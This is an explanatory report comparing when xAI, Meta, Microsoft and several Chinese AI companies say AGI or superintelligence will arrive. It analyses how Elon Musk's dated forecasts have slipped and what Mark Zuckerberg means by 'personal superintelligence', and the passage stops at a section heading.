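# When xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Chinese AI companies say AGI will arrive

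## What is being predicted, and by which companies?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) means a system that far exceeds people across most or all of those tasks. Leaders of AI companies often talk about when they expect one or the other, and some name a year. This report covers xAI, Meta and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance in China. All ten compete with the three labs that lead the field, which are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

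Comparing the companies' predicted years mostly doesn't show which is the most optimistic, because the years often refer to different events.

### What counts as AGI or superintelligence

Most definitions of AGI require a system to be as good as a person at nearly everything, but they differ over which person and which things. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just strong scores on narrow tests. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and then see whether it works out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin,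 2026), but that definition doesn't specify a test. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would judge AGI by economic growth instead.

Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), tried to make the idea measurable. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They give an AI system the kinds of test that psychologists give people and turn the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), and concluded that current systems were narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter at some specific tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which judges claims about AGI one definition at a time, treats that result as a clear failure to meet the definition. The definition requires parity on every main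 ability, so a system with vast knowledge and very poor long-term memory doesn't qualify.

Two papers from 2026 criticize using "human level" to define AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that the phrase has no fixed point of comparison, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the results, or how much time and money the human and the AI may each use. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects to Hassabis's definition in particular, arguing that human thinking isn't really general and that "cognitive tasks" leaves out physical ones such as moving around. Researchers can work around these objections by writing down a test, but a chief executive who says "AGI by 2029" on stage usually hasn't done so, which leaves no agreed way to tell in 2029 whether the forecast came true.

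On 3 September 2026, OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that it is now a marketing term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists disagreed with OpenAI about the model. Three days after the launch, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will reach AGI by year-end"), reported that an OpenAI executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI, with an internal AGI system due by the end of 2026. The two OpenAI statements conflict, but both could be sincere, since the speakers had the same models and were presumably holding them to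 different standards.

"Superintelligence" is defined even more loosely. Guy Zidkia, who runs a company called mylo AI, describes it as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field (interviewed in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set a much lower standard. He said in 2025 that an AI that could make scientific discoveries people cannot make on their own would start to feel like superintelligence (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). A system could meet Altman's standard in one science and fall well short of Zidkia's. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* defines both AGI and superintelligence as systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across a broad set of disciplines.

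In any American statement made after 29 September 2026, "superintelligence" may just mean AI. On that date President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have started using the term too, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. The White House has since launched a children's "super intelligence" competition, which is about existing AI.

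### The parts of a timeline claim

In an invented example, the head of a company called Larkfield AI tells investors on 1 March 2026, "We'll probably have an AI that can do any office job as well as a good employee by the end of 2028."

The *speaker* runs a company that is seeking money from the *audience*, a group of investors, and might choose different words for a regulator or for the staff. The *day* is 1 March 2026 and the *named date* is the end of 2028, so the *horizon*, the time between making a forecast and the date it names, is 34 months. The *threshold*, the level of capability that the forecast is about, is "any office job, as well as a good employee". The *stated probability* is "probably", which means better than even odds.

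Suppose Larkfield's head has a colleague who agrees on every detail of how AI will improve, but who uses "AGI" only for a system that can also run a laboratory and come up with new physics. The colleague predicts AGI in 2033. Their dates are five years apart only because they define AGI differently.

People can agree on the threshold and the probabilities and still give different dates, because they can choose different levels of confidence to report. Suppose three people all believe there is a 15% chance of the office-job AI by the end of 2026, a 60% chance by the end of 2028 and a 95% chance by the end of 2033. The first says it "could" arrive by the end of 2026, the second says "probably by the end of 2028", and the third says "almost certainly by 2033". "Could" is by far the weakest of these words, because the first speaker wouldn't be wrong even if 2026 ended without the system.

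Real forecasts get mixed up in this way. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pictures "powerful AI" as a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He writes that it could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". The news site Semafor opened its report on the essay with the near end of that range, two years. Altman's best-known remark is that he would be "very surprised" if extraordinarily capable models, able to do things that people cannot, did not exist by 2030. Altman is confident about a late date and Amodei is tentative about an early one, so the two men might hold much the same view. Quiroz-Gutierrez nevertheless ranks Altman as slightly less optimistic than rivals such as Amodei, and writes that Amodei believes AI *will* beat humans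 at almost everything *by* 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez links to an Ars Technica story for this, but its headline has "could" and "shortly after 2027".

The date of a statement also matters. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article is dated June 2026, but it updates one from September 2025, and Altman's remarks date from 2025. He said that AI might plausibly make discoveries beyond human reach "in another couple of years", which means 2027 if counted from the interview but 2028 if counted from the article's date. The evidence available to forecasters changes too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Forecasts from 2023, or even from the spring of 2026, predate the speedup he describes.

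In March 2027, Larkfield's head makes another forecast, saying that the office-job AI will probably arrive by the end of 2030. The horizon has grown from 34 months to 46, even though a year has gone by. The named date has moved two years later, which is the forecast's *slippage*. Slippage is meaningful only if the threshold stays about the same. If the speaker had kept to 2028 but changed "any office job" to "most office jobs", the date would look steady but the claim would be weaker. Dates can also come closer. Earlier in 2026, Hassabis gave a window of three to five years, and in October he gave one of two to three years. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures, though, so it's hard to say how far the forecast moved.

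*Undated claims*, such as "Superintelligence is coming", "AGI is near" and "AGI is certain", can't be scored because they set no deadline by which they could be proved wrong. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, made such a claim recently when he warned that superintelligence is coming soon. An undated claim can sound bolder than "probably by the end of 2028", particularly if it includes the word "certain", but a speaker who gives a date takes a bigger risk of being proved wrong. Undated claims can still show what a company is building towards, and they sometimes come with reasons worth weighing.

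For comparison, the leading labs' claims in 2026 varied. Brockman said AGI has arrived, Amodei said powerful AI could be one to two years off or considerably further, and Hassabis predicted AGI two to three years from October, or roughly 2028 to 2029.

### The ten companies

A *challenger* is a company that is trying to catch up with the leading AI developers and has little established AI revenue. A *hyperscaler* runs very large data centres and sells the computing or uses it itself. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* lists four American hyperscalers, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Meta and xAI are both hyperscalers and challengers, because they have the data centres and are also trying to catch up.

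By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so all ten companies below were at least somewhat behind. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were Chinese and some months behind the leading models.

**xAI** makes the Grok chatbot. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and since February 2026 it has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. Outside investors paid for xAI's early data centres. The company can now draw on SpaceX's income and on money from stock-market investors, who have been able to buy SpaceX shares since June 2026.

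**Meta** owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and advertising on them pays for its AI. Its Llama models were once the standard choice among open-weight models, but Brookings reports that Alibaba's are now more popular. Unlike Microsoft, Meta has no large cloud business that rents out its computing power, so it has to recoup its AI spending mostly through its own products.

**Microsoft** sells Windows, Office and the Azure cloud, and pays for AI out of those businesses. For years it relied on OpenAI for its best models, under a contract that barred it from pursuing AGI itself. After the two companies renegotiated, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who told Axios that frontier models from the team were "a good year or two" away. Microsoft has computing on the scale of the leaders but started building its own top-end models late. It is only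 partly a challenger, because it already earns a lot from selling AI, much of it OpenAI's.

The seven Chinese companies are all short of computing power because of US export controls on Nvidia's most advanced chips and their own smaller budgets. When Washington relaxed the rules for one type of chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies have responded by using their computing power more efficiently. Some of their performance may also come from *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation only partly explains the Chinese labs' performance, because they also publish technical advances that American AI leaders recognise as real.

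**DeepSeek** grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund whose profits paid for DeepSeek's research. This gave its founder, Liang Wenfeng, unusual freedom from outside investors. DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power, although both are now old models.

**Zhipu**, also called Z.ai, spun out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. It makes the GLM models and sells access to them, mainly to businesses and public bodies. Investors have covered most of its costs, and its shares have traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026.

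**Moonshot**, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot and depends on venture capital. Its engineers found a way to train a reasoning model that runs on very low-precision numbers, which makes it faster and cheaper to use. Alibaba and Tencent own stakes in Moonshot, so some of this challenger's funding comes from hyperscalers.

**Alibaba** is an online retailer with a large cloud business, and it funds its Qwen models from both. Many developers outside China build on Qwen. Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky has said that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on it. Alibaba earns money when customers run Qwen on its cloud, even when the model is free.

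**Baidu** runs China's best-known search engine and earns most of its money from advertising. It makes the Ernie models, and its AI also drives the cars of Apollo Go, a robotaxi service that is expanding into cities abroad.

**Tencent** owns the messaging app WeChat and one of the world's largest video-game businesses, which pay for its Hunyuan models. It also sells cloud services, including a growing range of AI services in emerging markets.

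**ByteDance** owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and pays for its AI work mainly with advertising revenue. It makes the Doubao chatbot, sells AI through a cloud platform called Volcano Engine, and has worked with the manufacturer ZTE to launch a phone on which Doubao operates other apps for the user.

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are challengers without a hyperscaler's resources. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu are hyperscalers by Chinese standards, and their older businesses would continue even if AGI took another twenty years.

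## What dates has Elon Musk given, and how have they fared?

In 2022, before he launched xAI, Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. At the company's launch in July 2023, he still expected AI that could beat any human at anything by around 2029. Nine months later, he thought AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. That didn't happen, and his latest date for something similar is the end of 2027.

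Musk also gives dates for a much higher threshold, AI that is smarter than all people combined. Those dates run from 2028 to 2031, so none has arrived yet. Headlines tend to confuse the two thresholds. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years* sounds like a forecast that AI will overtake a single person, but Musk's post was about the sum of all human intelligence.

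### Smarter than any one person

On 12 July 2023, the day he announced xAI, Musk told two members of Congress in a live audio conversation on Twitter that he would be surprised if "digital superintelligence" didn't exist in roughly five or six years, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*. He defined it as "smarter than any human, at anything", and said that beating the sum of all humans would be a higher bar, according to International Business Times. In xAI's first public talk, later that week, he thought 2029 was a realistic date for AGI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out "what the hell* (2023). A listener's notes in the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI* say he agreed with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted AGI by 2029, give or take a year.

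In March 2024, Musk gave an earlier date than Kurzweil, who had told a podcast that AI would match any person by 2029. Musk replied on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* quotes the exchange.

On 8 April 2024, Musk repeated the forecast to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in an episode of Tangen's podcast (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Elon Musk*). *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as saying that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes a looser forecast, "probably next year, within two years", for AGI in the sense of AI smarter than the smartest human. That two-year period ended in April 2026. In spring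 2024, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, put AGI more than ten years away.

Musk made similar forecasts over the next eighteen months. At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, he thought AI could do anything that any human can do "possibly within the next year or two", as New Atlas quotes him. According to Podex, a site that summarises talks, he said at the startup accelerator Y Combinator in June 2025 that he expected AI smarter than any human at anything that year or, "for sure", the next. On the All-In podcast in September 2025, he thought AI could be more intelligent than any individual by 2026, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025). Fortune (2025) also reported his date as 2026 that month, earlier than the dates it gave for Amodei and Altman.

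Around the same time, he began making forecasts about a specific model, Grok 5. The Independent quotes a September 2025 post in which he said xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5" and that he had never thought so before. On 18 October he put the probability at "10% and rising", according to the Tesla news site TeslaMagz. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* reports that in December he told employees the company might reach AGI as soon as 2026. The article relies on Business Insider's account of a leaked meeting, so there is no public recording to check.

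At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's official transcript. In mid-June he posted a narrower forecast about programming and using computers, which BASENOR's *Musk Predicts AI Will Hit Stockfish-Level Coding by End of 2026* (2026) reproduces. Stockfish is a chess program that no human can beat. His most recent date is in a post of 31 August 2026, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprints in full in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

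| Day | Venue | Threshold | Named date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2023 | Twitter conversation on xAI's launch day | "smarter than any human, at anything" | 2028 or 2029 | Open | International Business Times |
| July 2023 | xAI's first public talk | AGI | 2029 | Open | The Decoder |
| March 2024 | Post on X | Smarter than any single human | 2025, "probably" | Missed | FOX 35 Orlando |
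| 8 April 2024 | Interview with Tangen | Smarter than any one human | End of 2025, "probably" | Missed | Morris |
| October 2024 | Riyadh summit | Anything that any human can do | By October 2026, "possibly" | Missed | New Atlas |
| June 2025 | Y Combinator talk | Smarter than any human at anything | 2025, or "for sure" 2026 | 2025 missed, 2026 nearly over | Podex |
| September 2025 | All-In podcast | More intelligent than any individual | "Could" be 2026 | Due 31 December | Storyboard18 |
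| 18 October 2025 | Post on X | Grok 5 achieves AGI, 10% chance | None, depends on Grok 5 | Open | TeslaMagz |
| December 2025 | xAI staff meeting | AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence | As soon as 2026 | Due 31 December | Entrepreneur |
| 22 January 2026 | Davos | Smarter than any human | Possibly end of 2026, 2027 at the latest | Open | World Economic Forum |
| Mid-June 2026 | Post on X | "Stockfish-level coding and generalized computer use" | End of 2026 | Due 31 December | BASENOR |
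| 31 August 2026 | Post on X | "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open | Marcus |

Only Musk's forecasts for 2025 gave a firm date that has already passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades well-known predictions when they come due, marks the end-2025 forecast as missed. Musk could in principle dispute that grade, because he never proposed a test for "smarter than any one human". But GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, fell short even of the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which is a lower threshold than Musk's, the smartest human alive.

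### How far the date has moved

In the nearly 29 months between the Tangen interview and the post of 31 August 2026, Musk's date moved 24 months later, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. By this simple measure, the date moved about 25 days later for each month that passed.

The horizon did shrink a little, from about 21 months to 16. If it kept shrinking at that pace (five months for every 29 that pass), it would reach zero in roughly eight more years, around 2034. Two data points are too few to support a forecast, but the calculation shows how little closer Musk's date has come, even though he always describes it as near.

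The threshold changed as well. In April 2024 it was AI smarter than any one human. By August 2026 it was AI that can do anything digital, "that doesn't require shaping atoms", at a superhuman level. Leaving out physical work makes the new threshold easier to meet, but including every digital task makes it harder, because an AI could be smarter than any one human overall and still do some computer job worse than a specialist. If the new threshold is harder on balance, 24 months overstates how far Musk retreated.

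Two other comparisons mostly avoid this problem. Musk used nearly the same threshold with Tangen in April 2024 and at Davos in January 2026, and he gave an outer limit both times. The first was "within two years", or April 2026, and the second was "no later than next year", or the end of 2027. The limit moved by about 20 months in a little over 21. The other comparison starts with the Y Combinator talk, where, according to Podex, he expected AI smarter than any human at anything by 2026 "for sure". Fourteen months later, he had added a year to his forecast and no longer included physical work. It's hard to attribute all of the slippage to a stricter definition.

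Musk's forecast from xAI's launch day looks much better than the ones that replaced it. In July 2023 he expected AI "smarter than any human, at anything" in 2028 or 2029, and his current date, the end of 2027, is still earlier than that. If such a system arrives in 2028, his first forecast as head of xAI will have been right, and the dates that replaced it will have been too early.

### Smarter than everyone combined

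| Day | Venue | Threshold | Named date | Horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Post on X | Smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | About 5 years | FOX 35 Orlando |
| 8 April 2024 | Interview with Tangen | AI's total "sentient compute" exceeds all humans | About April 2029 | 5 years | Marcus |
| October 2024 | Riyadh summit | What all humans can do combined | 2028 or 2029 | 4 to 5 years | New Atlas |
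| September 2025 | All-In podcast | Outthinks all humankind | "Could" be 2030 | About 5 years | Storyboard18 |
| 22 January 2026 | Davos | Smarter than all of humanity collectively | 2030 or 2031 | About 5 years | World Economic Forum |
| 22 June 2026 | Post on X | Exceeds the sum of all human intelligence | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | 4 to 5 years | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |

All six forecasts are still open, as is a seventh from July 2026. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in "roughly five years", or around mid-2031. The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a shorter cut of the interview from 23 July, leads with the same forecast.

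Since March 2024, Musk has kept putting the date about five years away. Between the Tangen and Economist interviews, it moved back 27 months in a little over 27 months, so it got no closer. The lower end of the range in his June 2026 post is mid-2030, a smaller slip of about 14 months in 26. He offers these numbers as guesses, and a round figure like "five years" can easily hide a change of a year in either direction. Still, someone who had learned in those two years that AI was on schedule would now say it was about three years away.

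The bigger difficulty is working out what the threshold means. "Sentient compute" is an amount of thinking machinery, and enough data centres could reach it even if no single AI was a genius. "What all humans can do combined" is an amount of work. "Smarter than all of humanity collectively" is a level of ability, and it's the hardest to reach because humanity collectively includes every research institute and company. One X user replied to the June post that the sum of all mammal intelligence probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence, which might be "true but meaningless". That is a fair objection to any forecast that adds up intelligence, since a million mice have more brain cells than one physicist but can't do physics.

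### Grok 5 and xAI's own progress

When Musk first said Grok 5 had a chance of being AGI, in September 2025, it was supposed to be the next version of Grok. Later events at xAI bear on how much he could have known about Grok 5's chances.

Hoodline's *Musk Puts San Francisco On Three-Year Clock For xAI Survival* (2025) describes the December staff meeting as a call to get through the next two to three years while scaling up computing power and securing huge funding. When SpaceX bought xAI two months later, Musk said the purpose was to build data centres in orbit, according to Fortune (2026). In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was starting again from the foundations. By then nine of his eleven co-founders had left. That month he still predicted that xAI would catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within the year and then pass them, MIT Sloan Management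 Review Middle East reported.

When SpaceX's shares began trading in June, they opened at $150, which added about $180 billion to Musk's wealth in a day, according to Fortune (2026). The company also bought Cursor, an AI coding startup. Grok 4.5, the first model after the listing and the purchase, came out in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk called it "Opus-class", after Anthropic's Opus models, but faster and cheaper. The headline of The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* suggests he was less upbeat with his new colleagues and describes Grok as falling behind. In the Economist interview, he called Anthropic the current leader in AI and its Fable model "clearly the smartest".

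On 10 November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI hadn't released yet, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. International Business Times UK reported the remark, along with a new prediction that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. In the nearly fourteen months since the post about Grok 5's chance of being AGI, Musk's hopes for the model had shrunk from possibly matching people at everything to beating one competitor's product.

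Musk's 10% figure can't be scored on this evidence, because an ordinary Grok 5 would be the outcome he considered 90% likely. "And rising" is easier to criticise, because he was saying that the odds were improving, and within six months he was rebuilding the company. TeslaMagz also quotes him as writing that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", which he can't have meant literally if he also put the odds at 10%.

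Musk's forecasts for xAI are separate from his forecasts for AI in general, so a miss on one doesn't refute the other. Most of his dates are for when any company's AI will be smarter than people. If Anthropic built that AI by the date he gave, his forecast would be correct even though xAI had lost the race.

### The reasons behind the dates

Musk told Tangen he expected AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, citing a run of software breakthroughs and the growing stock of computers dedicated to AI. He thought that stock was growing at least tenfold every year, and probably tenfold every nine months.

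If the world's AI hardware grew tenfold a year, there would have been about 56 times as much by the end of 2025, about 21 months after the interview. At tenfold every nine months, there would have been about 215 times as much. Over the five years that Musk allowed for AI to overtake all of humanity, the same two rates give 100,000 times and nearly five million times. But he didn't estimate how much more hardware it would take to get from the chatbots of April 2024 to AI that matches the smartest human, so these rates can't be turned into a date. A reader could accept everything he said about hardware and still expect AGI in 2040. In Riyadh he said instead that AI is getting "10 times better per year", and admitted that this is difficult to quantify.

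Musk himself gives the best argument that hardware can't keep growing like this. In July 2023, according to the forum notes, he expected an electricity shortage within two years, and he later told Tangen that electricity supply was holding AI back. At Davos he said that AI chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply outside China grew by a few per cent a year. He thought that before the end of 2026 chipmakers might be making more chips than anyone could switch on.

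If AI hardware grows tenfold each year while the power supply grows by 4%, either each unit of hardware has to use nearly ten times less electricity every year, or AI has to take a bigger share of the power supply. But an industry that uses 1% of a country's electricity can only grow tenfold twice before it uses all of it.

Musk proposes putting the computers in space, where solar panels get sunlight all the time. At Davos he expected space to be the cheapest place for AI within two years, or three at the latest. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes a bolder forecast that in five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing every year, more than the total then on Earth. Musk puts average US electricity use at about 500 gigawatts. The plan needs SpaceX's Starship rocket to be fully reusable, which at Davos he hoped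 to prove during 2026. If hardware is what gets AI past all of humanity by 2030 or 2031, as Musk's reasoning implies, that forecast depends on his forecast for Starship. He has missed a rocket date before, having once planned to fly to Mars by 2024.

More hardware doesn't reliably produce a better model. Musk told The Economist that Chinese companies do well with relatively little computing power, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was getting close to Fable. xAI was behind, despite having some of the largest data centres in the industry. Hardware clearly helps, and Musk expects China to lead if it gets enough chips. But his examples suggest that what companies lack is often research, and research progress can't be scheduled like a tenfold increase in hardware.

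Musk also told Tangen that synthetic data and video of the real world would probably fill the gap as AI developers used up the available training text. DailyAI notes that Tesla, Musk's car company, probably has the largest collection of such video, from its cars' cameras. xAI can also train on posts from X, though critics have doubted their value. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter*, quotes the commentator Ed Zitron calling the use of X's spam-ridden data "digital inbreeding".

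Even if the data is excellent and might help xAI beat its rivals, that is no reason to expect AI as a whole to pass people by a particular year. xAI hasn't beaten its rivals, so the advantage can't have been very large so far. Driving footage also seems most useful for robots and cars, and the August 2026 forecast leaves out that kind of work.

All of these dates assume that nobody slows AI down, and Musk has gone back and forth on whether anyone should. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI. In the July 2026 interview he thought progress was unstoppable and people might as well "enjoy the ride". By September he had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Axios reported in December. Expecting superhuman AI next year is consistent with wanting it later. If governments did impose a slowdown, Musk's dates could turn out wrong for reasons that have little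 to do with his judgement of the technology.

### Marcus's bets, and the case for Musk

Marcus has been offering Musk bets for four years. In 2022 he challenged the 2029 date for AGI and proposed a list of tasks to settle it, including converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. His co-author Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, others joined in, and the pool reached $500,000, according to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022). Musk didn't respond. Marcus then offered him $1 million against each of the forecasts from April 2024 and August 2026, and Musk didn't answer either offer.

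Musk's refusal to bet is weak evidence about what he believes, because a million dollars would mean little to the richest man in the world and losing would have been embarrassing. The offers matter more because Marcus listed tasks that would show who was right, which Musk has never done.

Marcus mainly objects that Musk keeps making the same prediction "with the dates quietly moved back". He adds that Musk's forecasts always err in the direction that raises his companies' share prices, and that most journalists repeat them without mentioning the earlier ones. He also thinks the August 2026 forecast itself is wrong, because AI still makes things up and can't write a Pulitzer-worthy novel. By his count, AI had solved roughly zero of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024.

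The record supports Morris on the dates, and it fits what Musk has done elsewhere. Morris points to self-driving Teslas, which Musk kept saying were close, and to the Cybertruck, which came out more than two years late. Musk calls himself "pathologically optimistic" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*), and at Davos he told his audience that it's better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". A forecaster with that view will usually name dates that are too early, so anyone using Musk's dates should add some years.

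Musk's motive is harder to establish. He was looking for investors at the time of the Tangen interview, and xAI was in talks about a $40 billion valuation when he spoke in Riyadh. But he has been raising money for most of xAI's existence, so nearly any forecast he made would have coincided with fundraising. Determining whether being a challenger leads to early dates would require comparing all ten companies.

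Marcus's case is weaker on AI itself. He made his count on 2 September 2026, and by that autumn AI systems were doing large amounts of the work described in the 2022 challenge about mathematical proofs. Musk told The Economist in July that AI was already better at writing software than at least 90% of professional software engineers. That is his own estimate, and writing code is only part of an engineer's job, but by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Other forecasters were also moving toward Musk's view. Marcus himself quotes Altman saying in September that a year earlier he hadn't expected a short-term path to superintelligence, and that now "it may happen".

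The best defence of Musk is that he was right to expect rapid progress, even though he got the date wrong. If AI passes the smartest human in 2028, his April 2024 forecast will have been about three years early, while a forecast of "more than ten years" made that spring will have been at least six years late. For a government deciding in 2024 whether to prepare, Musk's error would have been the less harmful one.

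This defence is only partly convincing, because plenty of people expected rapid progress in 2024 without promising AI smarter than any human by the following year. They deserve more credit than Musk for getting the direction right. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by August 2026 and graded four of them as missed, including one by Altman and one by Amodei, so Musk isn't alone in naming dates that were too early. He stands out because he missed and then named a new date just as confidently, without explaining what he had got wrong.

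Musk's August 2026 forecast is easier to check than the one he made to Tangen. He predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which will be wrong if the best people still clearly beat the best AI at even one kind of computer work.

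## What does Mark Zuckerberg mean by superintelligence, and when does he expect it?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, mostly avoids naming a year for superintelligence, unlike Musk, who names years and then has to move them. The closest he has come to a date was in an August 2026 essay, where he wrote that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He hasn't proposed a test for it either. In the essay, he uses the word for both an assistant that plans his daughter's baking and a machine that could command more intelligence than everyone else combined.

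He does give dates for smaller milestones, such as AI writing a certain amount of code. His argument for spending heavily on superintelligence now doesn't depend on when it will arrive.

### From general intelligence to superintelligence

In January 2024, Zuckerberg made general intelligence Meta's long-term goal and said he wanted to open source much of it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview later that year about Meta's Llama 3 model, included "Open sourcing towards AGI" among its topics.

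By mid-2025 Meta's goal was superintelligence. On 30 June, Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was putting the company's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He hired Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, a company that labels training data, to run it. In the memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained and printed in full, Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that Meta's vision was "personal superintelligence for everyone". A month later, in a published letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight".

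Meta raised its goal in 2025, a year when, according to *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026), it fell behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI leaders also disagreed about how close superintelligence was.

### What the 2025 letter claims

In the letter, Zuckerberg gives one piece of evidence that superintelligence is near. He writes that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", which he calls "slow for now, but undeniable".

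Self-improvement means AI speeding up the research that produces the next, stronger AI. It matters for timelines because each gain might make the next one come sooner, if the gains hold up. Suppose an AI makes a research team 10% faster, and the better AI they build makes them another 10% faster. After ten such rounds, the team works about 2.6 times as fast. If each round's gain is only half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the team never gets more than about 21% faster. The first round is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one will follow. Zuckerberg doesn't describe what Meta's systems improved, by how much, or whether the gains were growing, so nobody can work out a date from his letter.

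Two phrases in it could be mistaken for dates for superintelligence. He expects AI to improve all our existing systems "in the coming years", which is a forecast about AI in general. He also writes that the rest of the decade "seems likely to be the decisive period" for determining which path the technology takes. He could easily be right about that without superintelligence arriving by then. For example, governments and companies could settle by 2029 who will control AI and what it will be for, even if superintelligence took until 2045.

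Zuckerberg doesn't define superintelligence in the letter. He writes mostly about what would make it "personal", which is who directs it and what they use it for. Everyone would have their own superintelligence, which "knows us deeply" and helps with whatever they want to do, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasts this with unnamed others in the industry who want to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work", leaving humanity to live on a "dole" of its output.

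The word "personal" makes Zuckerberg's threshold for superintelligence harder to define. His examples include having an adventure and being a better friend, and an AI could help with either without being smarter than anyone. It would mostly need a good memory and access to the user's calendar. An AI that made discoveries no scientist could make would be superintelligent in the usual sense, but it would not be personal if only ten laboratories could use it. Meta could reach "personal superintelligence for everyone" largely by signing up users, unless somebody also holds it to a standard of ability.

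### What the 2026 essay adds

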